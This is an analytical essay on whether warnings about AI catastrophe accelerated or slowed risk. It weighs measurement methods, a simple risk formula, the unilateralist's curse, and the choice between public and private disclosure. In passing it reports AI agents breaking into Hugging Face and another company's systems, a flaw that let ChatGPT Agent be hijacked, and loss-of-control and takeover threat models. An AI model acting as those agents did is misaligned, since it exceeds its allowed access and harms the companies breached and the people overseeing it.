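Process tracing tests a causal story against documents. Some evidence has to exist if the story is true. The story that the SpaceX meeting gave Musk the idea for OpenAI fails this test, because his emails show that he had already agreed to the plan. Other evidence would be surprising if the story were false. For example, it would be surprising for the AI Act to mention models that copy themselves if warnings about loss of control had never reached its drafters. This method has produced the firmest findings about the warnings so far. It works best where a lawsuit or an archive has exposed private messages, but it can't measure a warning's contribution in months or points.

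An event study measures how far a quantity departs from its earlier trend just after a dated warning. This is hard to do for AI warnings because other news often comes out at about the same time. On 30 November 2026 Burnham published the letter from Britain's institute, Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Altman and Brockman published theirs, so nobody could say which of them caused a change in the first days of December. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, briefly passed $1 trillion in market value on the day of the extinction statement, but investors were mainly reacting to a sales forecast it had issued six days earlier. Even if a warning were the only news, its effect on share prices would be hard to interpret, since it might raise an AI company's share price by making its product sound powerful or lower it by making regulation more likely.

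Comparing countries removes influences that affect all of them equally, such as a new model from OpenAI, but it also removes any effect of the warning that they all share. If a warning led a founder in California to build something that endangered the whole planet, Britain and France would be in equal danger and the comparison would show no effect. The method is better suited to explaining policy, such as why one government opened a safety institute months before another.

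Randomly assigning who reads a warning solves the problem of common causes, but researchers can only do this with people they can recruit, and those people hardly ever include anyone about to found an AI lab.

#### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is the only one of these methods that can target the net effect directly. A researcher could ask the same experts for the chance of catastrophe with and without the warnings, then ask about the steps in between, such as how much later AI would have arrived without them, and check whether the answers are consistent.

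Specialists' estimates of the danger differ by far more than any plausible effect of a warning, but someone who overestimates the danger by 30 percentage points both with and without the warning can still get the difference right. Selection bias is a more serious problem. Most of the people who know this history best joined the field because a warning had persuaded them, and several have publicly blamed or defended their friends. Surveying more of them would not correct an error they all share.

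#### Simulations and games

Simulations let researchers change one thing and rerun history, though only inside the model. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement: knowing which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, and knowing whether a better score reflects better performance in actual use. The model's forecast depends on a debatable assumption about how fast AI improves at each. AI that outperforms top human experts arrives in June 2027 if AI improves equally fast at both, but 20 months later, in February 2029, if it improves only a sixth as fast at the second.

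The difference between the dates from two runs of the same model is usually more trustworthy than either date, because many of the errors occur in both runs. Lifland compared runs in this way to estimate a delay of two to three days for Anthropic's six-week pause. But he describes his estimates for longer waiting periods as medians of wide distributions. The simulations also don't estimate how much a delay would reduce risk. Gould and Bostock leave open whether even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be enough to reduce it.

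Game models give conflicting predictions about how people respond to danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a larger catastrophe doesn't slow a race once it has begun. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two companies can each deploy a powerful AI. Whoever goes first gets 100 if it works and the other gets nothing, but there is a 20 percent chance that it fails and each company loses D. A company that goes first can expect 80 − 0.2D, and one that lets its rival go first can expect −0.2D. Going first is better by 80, whatever D is. If D is 1,000, a company expects to lose 120 by going first and 200 by waiting. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

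In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, a large enough danger can instead make mutual restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's players decide whether to race at all, while Tan's are already racing and assume the rival will continue. If Tan is right, the same warning might have helped in 2009 and done nothing in 2026. Tan also predicts that disasters short of extinction won't deter anyone. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, is some evidence against this, although the pause lasted only weeks.

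### A calculation with three numbers

The main trade-off fits into a short formula. Suppose the warnings bring dangerous AI forward by m months, each lost month adds h percentage points to the risk, and the mitigation that the warnings prompt removes k points. Then

net change in risk = mh − k.

When m = 12, k = 2 and h = 0.1, the lost year adds 1.2 points and the risk falls by 0.8 points overall. If h is 0.3 instead, the lost year adds 3.6 points and the risk rises by 1.6 points overall. The risk rises overall whenever h is greater than k/m, which is about 0.17 here. These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how much the result depends on m when k stays at 2.

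| Months brought forward (m) | Net change if h = 0.1 | Net change if h = 0.3 | Value of h at which the sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.6 points | −0.8 points | 0.50 |
| 12 | −0.8 points | +1.6 points | 0.17 |
| 60 | +4.0 points | +16.0 points | 0.03 |

#### How many months?

Of the three numbers, m is the only one for which people have published guesses about the actual effect of the warnings or the companies they inspired. In 2023 an online commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to advanced AI by three to five months. The commenter argued that few companies were then near the frontier, so OpenAI could have taken its time if Anthropic had not existed. Instead, in the commenter's view, OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early, and each new feature from one company pushed the other to respond.

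The writer the commenter was answering objected that releasing a product some months early is very different from bringing advanced AI forward by the same amount. The writer argued that research would have continued before a later ChatGPT release, and that the companies already in the field had enough money to work at nearly full speed. A later release would also have delayed government attention, which the writer said anyone who wants regulation should count as a loss. The commenter replied that the true figure was probably higher, because early excitement attracts money and talent that speed up all later work.

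The objection is convincing about the research, which did not depend on the release date, but less convincing about investment, because ChatGPT drew in investors who had ignored GPT-3. Most of that investment would presumably have come a few months later anyway, though, so the early release probably gained no more than those few months.

The four-month figure is also a guess about one company. Guesses for the warnings as a whole range from six months to five years. A calculation for Anthropic alone should count only the mitigation that came from Anthropic.

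#### What is a month worth?

Nobody seems to have estimated h for the months that may have been lost because of the warnings, so one can only infer it from guesses that people made for other purposes. One forecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 percent if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030 and 55 percent if it arrives in the 2030s. That is a drop of about 0.06 percentage points a month between the midpoints of those periods, well below the 0.17 at which the sign flips in the example. Another writer thought that a well-timed five-year pause devoted to safety could halve the risk. That would be 0.42 points a month if the risk starts at 50 percent, well above the threshold, and 0.17 if it starts at 20 percent.

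These guesses differ partly because they are about different months. A planned pause comes late, when researchers have powerful models to study and a good idea of what is wrong with them. In an ordinary month in 2012, there were far fewer safety researchers and no models like today's. Bostrom also values late months more in many of his scenarios, where the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns, however, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If the months lost to the warnings were mainly early ones, h may be near the low end.

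Amodei and Lifland also disagree about the value of the late months. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, whereas Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the widest range of risk estimates, from 7 percent with ten years of preparation to 75 percent with almost no effort, but these estimates combine the effect of more time with the effect of more political will.

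Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives reasons why AI that arrives later might be less likely to take over. The safety field would have more people and money, other sciences might have produced useful ideas, and governments would have had more time to notice the danger. AI would also probably improve more slowly once it began to automate its own research, partly because the same difficulties that delayed its arrival would slow its later progress.

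The last of these reasons is easy to misapply to the warnings. Learning that AI is difficult to build is a reason to expect both a later arrival and a slower climb. But the warnings didn't make AI any easier to build. They may have led people to start earlier on an equally hard problem, and a late start might even produce a faster climb, as it does in Manheim's story. So even if AI is safer when it arrives late because it is difficult to build, it may not be safer when it arrives late because people started later.

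h could even be negative for some months. Forethought points out that current models gain a deep understanding of human values by learning from human writing, which may make them easier to align than models trained from scratch to win games. If a delay gave a less manageable kind of AI time to overtake current models, it would have been better to lose those months.

#### What did mitigation remove?

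No one has published a figure for k either, and it is the hardest of the three to estimate because mitigation includes so many different things. One part of mitigation can be expressed in months. If the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated is right, a government that adopted the 60-day waiting period would restore about four months, or 0.4 or 1.2 points at the two values of h in the table. No government has adopted the rule. Tests, incident reports and research into how models work can't be converted into months, because they change what happens in a month rather than how many months there are.

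Because all three numbers are uncertain, the warnings could have either raised or lowered the risk. Suppose m could be anywhere from 3 to 60 months, h from 0.03 to 0.3 and k from 0.5 to 5, with every doubling within a range equally likely. The chance that the warnings raised the risk is then about 44 percent. These ranges are as invented as the single figures, and narrowing any of them could change the answer a lot. But they are not obviously too wide, since published guesses for m alone differ by a factor of ten or more.

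### If the labs count, does the safety field?

People disagree most about what to include in k. In a discussion among people who recruit others to work on catastrophic risks, one participant said that if such recruitment is blamed for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it has probably done far more harm than good so far. Habryka regrets his community's part in founding the three labs, but he answered that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. Among the benefits, he listed a long public record of concern about the problem and attempts to solve it, and a place where people look for ideas now that the danger seems close. He thought these might outweigh the acceleration, though he found it plausible that they did not.

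Others argue that safety researchers are a small share of the people making AI more capable but a large share of those trying to make it safe. If their work helps with both, it probably has a larger effect on safety. Critics reply that helping to found a frontier lab is also capabilities work, and that if it is counted, the safety community accounts for a considerable share of the past decade's progress in capabilities.

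Defenders and critics of the warnings should apply the same test to the AI labs and to the field of safety research. Defenders who argue that other people would have built the labs anyway should ask whether other people would also have done the safety research. Companies would have paid for some of it. Critics who blame the warnings for labs that exist partly because of Google or Musk should also give the warnings credit for the safety field, even though universities and companies helped build it.

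Extra time before AI arrives is more valuable if people use it to reduce the risk. If nobody had warned about AI, an extra year would have contained very little work on loss of control. The formula treats h and k as separate, but the mitigation that the warnings prompted affects how valuable each month is. The following invented figures give the chance of catastrophe in four worlds.

| | AI arrives a year earlier | AI arrives a year later |
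|---|---|---|
| With a safety field | 18.6% | 16.2% |
| Without a safety field | 20.6% | 20.0% |

If the warnings produced both the field and the early start, the risk is 18.6 percent in the actual world and would have been 20.0 percent without the warnings, so they lowered it by 1.4 percentage points.

A careless calculation can get the opposite sign from the same table. In the worlds with a safety field, losing a year adds 18.6 − 16.2 = 2.4 points of risk. In the worlds where AI comes early, the field removes 20.6 − 18.6 = 2.0 points. Combining these figures would suggest that the warnings raised the risk by 0.4 points. But this counts the loss of a year of safety research against the warnings without crediting them for that research. If the lost year adds 2.4 points, the field's benefit has to be measured in the worlds where AI comes later. There it is 20.0 − 16.2 = 3.8 points, and the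 total is again −1.4.

People who regret the warnings often seem to have in mind the 16.2 percent world, where researchers took the danger seriously and nobody hurried. Silence wouldn't have produced that world, which would have required different warnings or different readers. It is reasonable to regret that people didn't warn differently, and Wei Dai's complaint about MIRI is a regret of this kind, but estimating the net effect means comparing the actual warnings with no warnings at all.

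If the field had lowered the risk in the early world by only 0.5 points, from 20.6 percent to 20.1, the warnings would have raised the risk by 0.1 points, which would support the critics. The dispute therefore depends on whether safety research and testing work, which can't be determined from the documents about who founded which company.

### One warning to one audience

Whether a warning raises or lowers risk is easier to establish for a single warning to a single reader, at least in some cases. One example is the American institute's report to OpenAI about ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI was already building AI as fast as it could. The report described particular flaws, and nothing in it would have helped anybody build a stronger model or persuaded anyone new to try. OpenAI repaired the flaws at once. The report almost certainly made it harder to take over users' accounts, and it probably lowered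 the risk of catastrophe by a tiny amount, because criminals or a misbehaving AI could use hijacked agents in a larger attack. One day's repairs can hardly have changed OpenAI's sales much, so the more secure product would have earned it little extra money for the race.

It can be unclear whether a warning did more good than harm, even when only one person heard it. Hassabis told Musk privately that a dangerous AI could follow people to Mars. Musk invested in DeepMind, later pledged money for safety research and then co-founded OpenAI. Even if the conversation caused all of this, which nobody can show, its net effect could be good or bad. Musk had the means to respond in almost any way, including by building the technology himself, and several of his responses had opposing effects on the risk.

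Whether a warning raises or lowers risk is clearest when the warning is specific, its reader has few ways to race to build AI, and the response comes soon enough to observe. Warnings that meet these conditions usually have small effects. A general warning that superintelligence may kill everyone meets none of them, but could raise or lower the risk far more.

The effect of a public warning is also hard to estimate because its author can't choose the audience. The extinction statement probably lowered the risk a little through its effect on British officials. Sunak gave them a body to test models with, and they had no national superintelligence project to speed up. But the statement also reached investors, engineers and foreign governments. If the British response removed 0.1 points of risk and h is 0.1, one founder who read the statement and brought dangerous AI forward by a month would cancel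 that reduction. The effect on officials is therefore useful to know, but not enough to estimate the statement's net effect.

Governments could learn more about the effects of warnings by randomising when they give them. For example, a safety institute that plans to brief the 50 American state governments on a general danger could choose 25 at random to brief first and brief the others three months later. Delaying a warning about an urgent flaw would be wrong, but a general forecast can usually wait that long. Researchers would then compare what the two groups did during those three months. They would have to record new subsidies for data centres and AI companies as well as new rules and tests, because a study that recorded only mitigation would miss any increase in support for AI. If the briefed states wrote more safety rules and spent no more on AI, researchers could be fairly confident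 that the warning's net effect on that audience was beneficial. If the briefed states did more of both, the researchers would again need to know what a month is worth.

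## Should people who expect a catastrophe say so publicly?

A researcher who expects an AI catastrophe has to decide what to say long before anyone can measure the net effect of saying it. The researcher needs to judge only whether one more warning would raise or lower the risk, not whether all the warnings since 2000 did good, because nobody can take those back.

The researcher has roughly four options, which differ in who hears the warning and which of its claims (feasibility, power and loss of control) reach that audience.

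| Policy | Who hears it | Which claims get through |
|---|---|---|
| Full publicity | Everyone, including investors, engineers and rival governments | All three, though readers choose which to believe |
| Private briefing of officials | A few officials and whoever they tell | All three, with time for questions about control |
| Publishing the danger but saying less about feasibility or power | Everyone | Mainly loss of control, though readers can guess the rest |
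| Silence | Nobody | None from the researcher, while AI companies keep promoting feasibility and power |

It is hard to publicize the danger of AI without also publicizing how powerful it could be and how soon it might be built. A machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and a reader told to worry now will conclude that somebody may build it soon. A writer can still leave out technical details and claims about military supremacy, which would mostly interest people who want to build it. But leaving out the timing would weaken the warning, because officials seldom prioritize a problem they expect to arrive after they leave office.

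In 2005 few people talked about superintelligence, so if those worried about it had kept quiet, fewer people would have heard any of the three claims. Now companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars advertise the first two, so a researcher who keeps quiet mainly withholds the claim about losing control, which is the one most likely to make a reader hesitate.

For years, the AI safety field's approach was close to private briefing. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, researchers worked through closed meetings and long technical posts, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller anyway. The quiet approach also left public advocacy to others, such as Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, which has reported raising more than $75 million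 to promote AI.

### Reasons to say less

Some people who want a pause in AI development are uneasy about campaigning for one. One of them, writing online, thought the early warnings had probably done more good than harm because they created the field of alignment research, but gave pause campaigns only about a 50:50 chance of doing more good than harm. The writer pointed out that politicians haven't read the long arguments about control and are used to treating issues as contests. Like the founders of the AI labs, some governments may try to build the technology first, and they have far more power than a start-up. Landau-Taylor has the same worry about campaigners who now lobby Western governments, and Cowen predicted much the same response from security officials.

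Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls it "pessimization" when an organisation devoted to some goal brings about the opposite, and he thinks this is particularly common among activist groups. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases and that looking for the particular mistake is more useful. With AI warnings, one such mistake may be raising the alarm without asking for anything, which leaves readers to choose their own response. Campaigners can now ask for many things, such as audits and a waiting period between models. But concrete requests don't guarantee that a warning won't backfire, since Altman was preparing a letter on regulation when he proposed OpenAI.

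In 2023 one researcher raised another worry, that the warnings had succeeded too early. If extinction-level AI was still decades away, politicians who had taken the warnings seriously would look foolish by 2028 and be harder to persuade when the danger came. Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would laugh at those who had worried. Others expected that useful and apparently harmless products would make the warnings look silly. By late 2026 the first group's prediction had held up better. Two signatories of the extinction statement, Altman and Hassabis, were backing a slowdown, and AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The worry is still a good reason to avoid precise dates. Tallinn's forecast was conditional, but if its five years run out in 2031 and nothing terrible has happened, few people will remember the condition.

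Frightening the public may also lead to violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. The campaign group PauseAI, whose chat forum he had reportedly used, condemned the attack. Transformer points out that the climate movement issued dire warnings for decades without causing much violence of this kind, and argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. One attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence, but people who tell the public that particular companies may kill them should take the possibility seriously.

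### The unilateralist's curse

When many people can publish a warning, the least cautious person can decide for everyone, even if they all weigh the dangers carefully. The same problem arises with founders of AI labs. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined several people who care only about the common good and can each act alone, for example by publishing a discovery. Each person estimates the value of acting, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one person mistakenly estimates that its value is positive.

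In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true value of publishing is −1. One person acting alone then publishes by mistake about 16 percent of the time. With N people, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.84ᴺ,

which is about 50 percent for four people, 58 percent for five and 97 percent for twenty. Nobody in the model is reckless or biased.

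Bostrom and colleagues offer the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell no one. Other scientists had probably noticed this too and kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany might be working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by this account started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat never went public, so his case also shows that a private warning can be enough to start a weapons programme.

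People can counter the curse by sharing their reasons, holding a vote or deferring to an institution. If they can't communicate, each can estimate the value of publishing assuming that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should publish whenever their estimate of that value is above 0, but with four people, each should publish only if their estimate is above 1.

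The unilateralist's curse is a weaker objection to publishing forecasts of AI catastrophe than it looks, even though hundreds of people could publish one. The model doesn't show that publishing is harmful, and if it is beneficial, somebody will almost certainly publish, which is the best outcome. In the model, people also make independent errors when they judge the value of publishing. People who worry about AI have often read the same books and made the same mistakes, so a group of twenty is less likely to include someone who overestimates that value than twenty independent judges would be. Finally, most of the harm from revealing an idea comes from the first few people who reveal it, and the first few people to warn of AI catastrophe did so more than 20 years ago.

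A group that needs everyone's consent can have the opposite problem, because its most cautious member can block a useful step. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the same curse. Something similar may affect joint statements on AI. About ten civil society groups, most of which had already signed a call for "red lines" on AI, recently prepared a submission to an international consultation. Their final text named no specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading.

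Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment and the loss of funding or promotion already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule against it would do more harm than good. The argument applies to employees of AI labs, who may risk their jobs and friendships by speaking out. One commenter on the post suggests that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to release a modified mosquito, but it helps a forecaster less, because publishing a forecast is already a way of acting on it.

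### Reasons to speak plainly

Many campaigners answer the worry that warnings draw attention to superintelligence by pointing out that the labs already know about it, since the heads of the leading companies issue some of the best-known warnings themselves. This is true of the labs, but warnings can still draw the attention of investors, engineers and governments. One campaigner argued that government projects might even slow the race by dividing the available talent and chips, but a government could also pay for more of both.

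Another argument for speaking publicly is about honesty. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, Soares responds to people who advise talking about job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use instead. He thinks that when speakers press an argument they consider secondary, it never quite makes sense, so listeners notice and stop trusting them. He also argues that focusing on these other harms leads to the wrong remedies, since a rule on deepfakes does nothing about superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar harms to extinction.

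These arguments are strong against passing off a lesser fear as the main one, but weaker against other ways of avoiding a public warning. A researcher who briefs a minister in private, or who declines to comment, hasn't misled anybody. A campaign about jobs isn't dishonest either if the campaigners really care about jobs, though Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement built on such causes would eventually drop existential risk.

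In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that bluntness works, drawing largely on his own meetings. He describes a dinner where the other guests mentioned only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also showed their book to about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately.

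This shows that officials can hear the word "extinction" without dismissing the speaker. It is weaker evidence about what they will do next, and Cowen expected national security professionals in particular to respond by racing. At least one endorser seems to favor cooperation instead. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security official, wrote that governments must take "collective and effective action".

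Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, to be much more explicit about the risk of extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because its requirements were too mild for a threat to everyone's life. He admits that the veto is consistent with both explanations. The drafter later found the book's endorsements surprising, but noted that the success of bluntness in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked two years earlier.

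The best argument for speaking now is that many policymakers still haven't heard the case. In mid-2026 the head of a think tank that briefs officials on AI risk wrote that most people who organise AI summits or work on AI at international bodies had never had a serious conversation about that risk. By one count, 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI, about 7 percent raised something like loss of control and fewer than 1 percent mentioned human extinction. Companies were better represented in policy discussions. In 2023, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI were with industry.

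The think tank's head has an interest in concluding that more briefings are needed, and some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. Awareness also rose quickly in the months that followed, at least in London, Washington and Beijing. Still, an official who knows AI only through the companies selling it has probably heard a lot about its power and very little about how hard it is to control. A briefing can correct that. It can also explain the reason for each recommendation, which matters because an official who adopts a testing rule without understanding its purpose is likely to drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

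### Telling one government first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a different kind of danger more selectively. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They then told the public that the weaknesses existed, but withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

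Anthropic had been more open in the summer, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals could do little with the details, while other cryptographers could learn from them.

The December disclosure went less smoothly. On the 2nd, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption. Two days earlier Anthropic had published unrelated research on that newer encryption, and many people couldn't tell whether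 the two were connected. Britain's cyber agency, which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research, but wouldn't name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin plunged and an American official felt the need to say that people didn't have to hoard food. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to switch quickly anyway. Even with the methods withheld, a hostile government now knows that there is something to find and that AI can find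 it, much as Flyorov learned from the silence of American physicists. But the warning gave defenders a reason to hurry, which they would not have had if the companies had told nobody.

This approach could work because a remedy already existed. The newer standards use different mathematics, and Britain's cyber agency estimates that they already protect about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic. A bank that reads the warning can install them without waiting for its rivals or a treaty. An uncontrollable superintelligence has no such replacement. The nearest equivalent is not building it, which works only if everyone capable of building it holds back.

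The companies could also warn defenders that some of this cryptography is weak without revealing the method of breaking it, which is useful mainly to attackers. A forecast about AI as a whole is harder to separate from the dangerous knowledge, because the claims that tempt a founder or a general are part of the warning. Those claims have also been public for decades, and anyone can repeat them, whereas only two companies are publicly known to have held the cryptographic results.

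Britain's agency could call the discovery valid without revealing it because mathematicians can check an attack on a cipher. Nobody can check a forecast that superintelligence will escape control in the same way, so a government that received one in secret would have to rely on its own advisers, and outside experts couldn't point out the advisers' mistakes.

Deciding whom to warn first is even harder. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it might have wanted to use the weaknesses before others repaired them. But the United States depends on secure networks, so the agency also had a strong reason to spread the warning. A government that hears privately that AI will bring enormous power has less reason to share the news and more reason to start building AI itself.

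Labs could still use the December procedure for narrower findings. If a company discovered a training method that made AI much better at AI research, it could explain the method to a safety institute and tell the public only that such a method exists. The company would then have to trust the government not to use the method.
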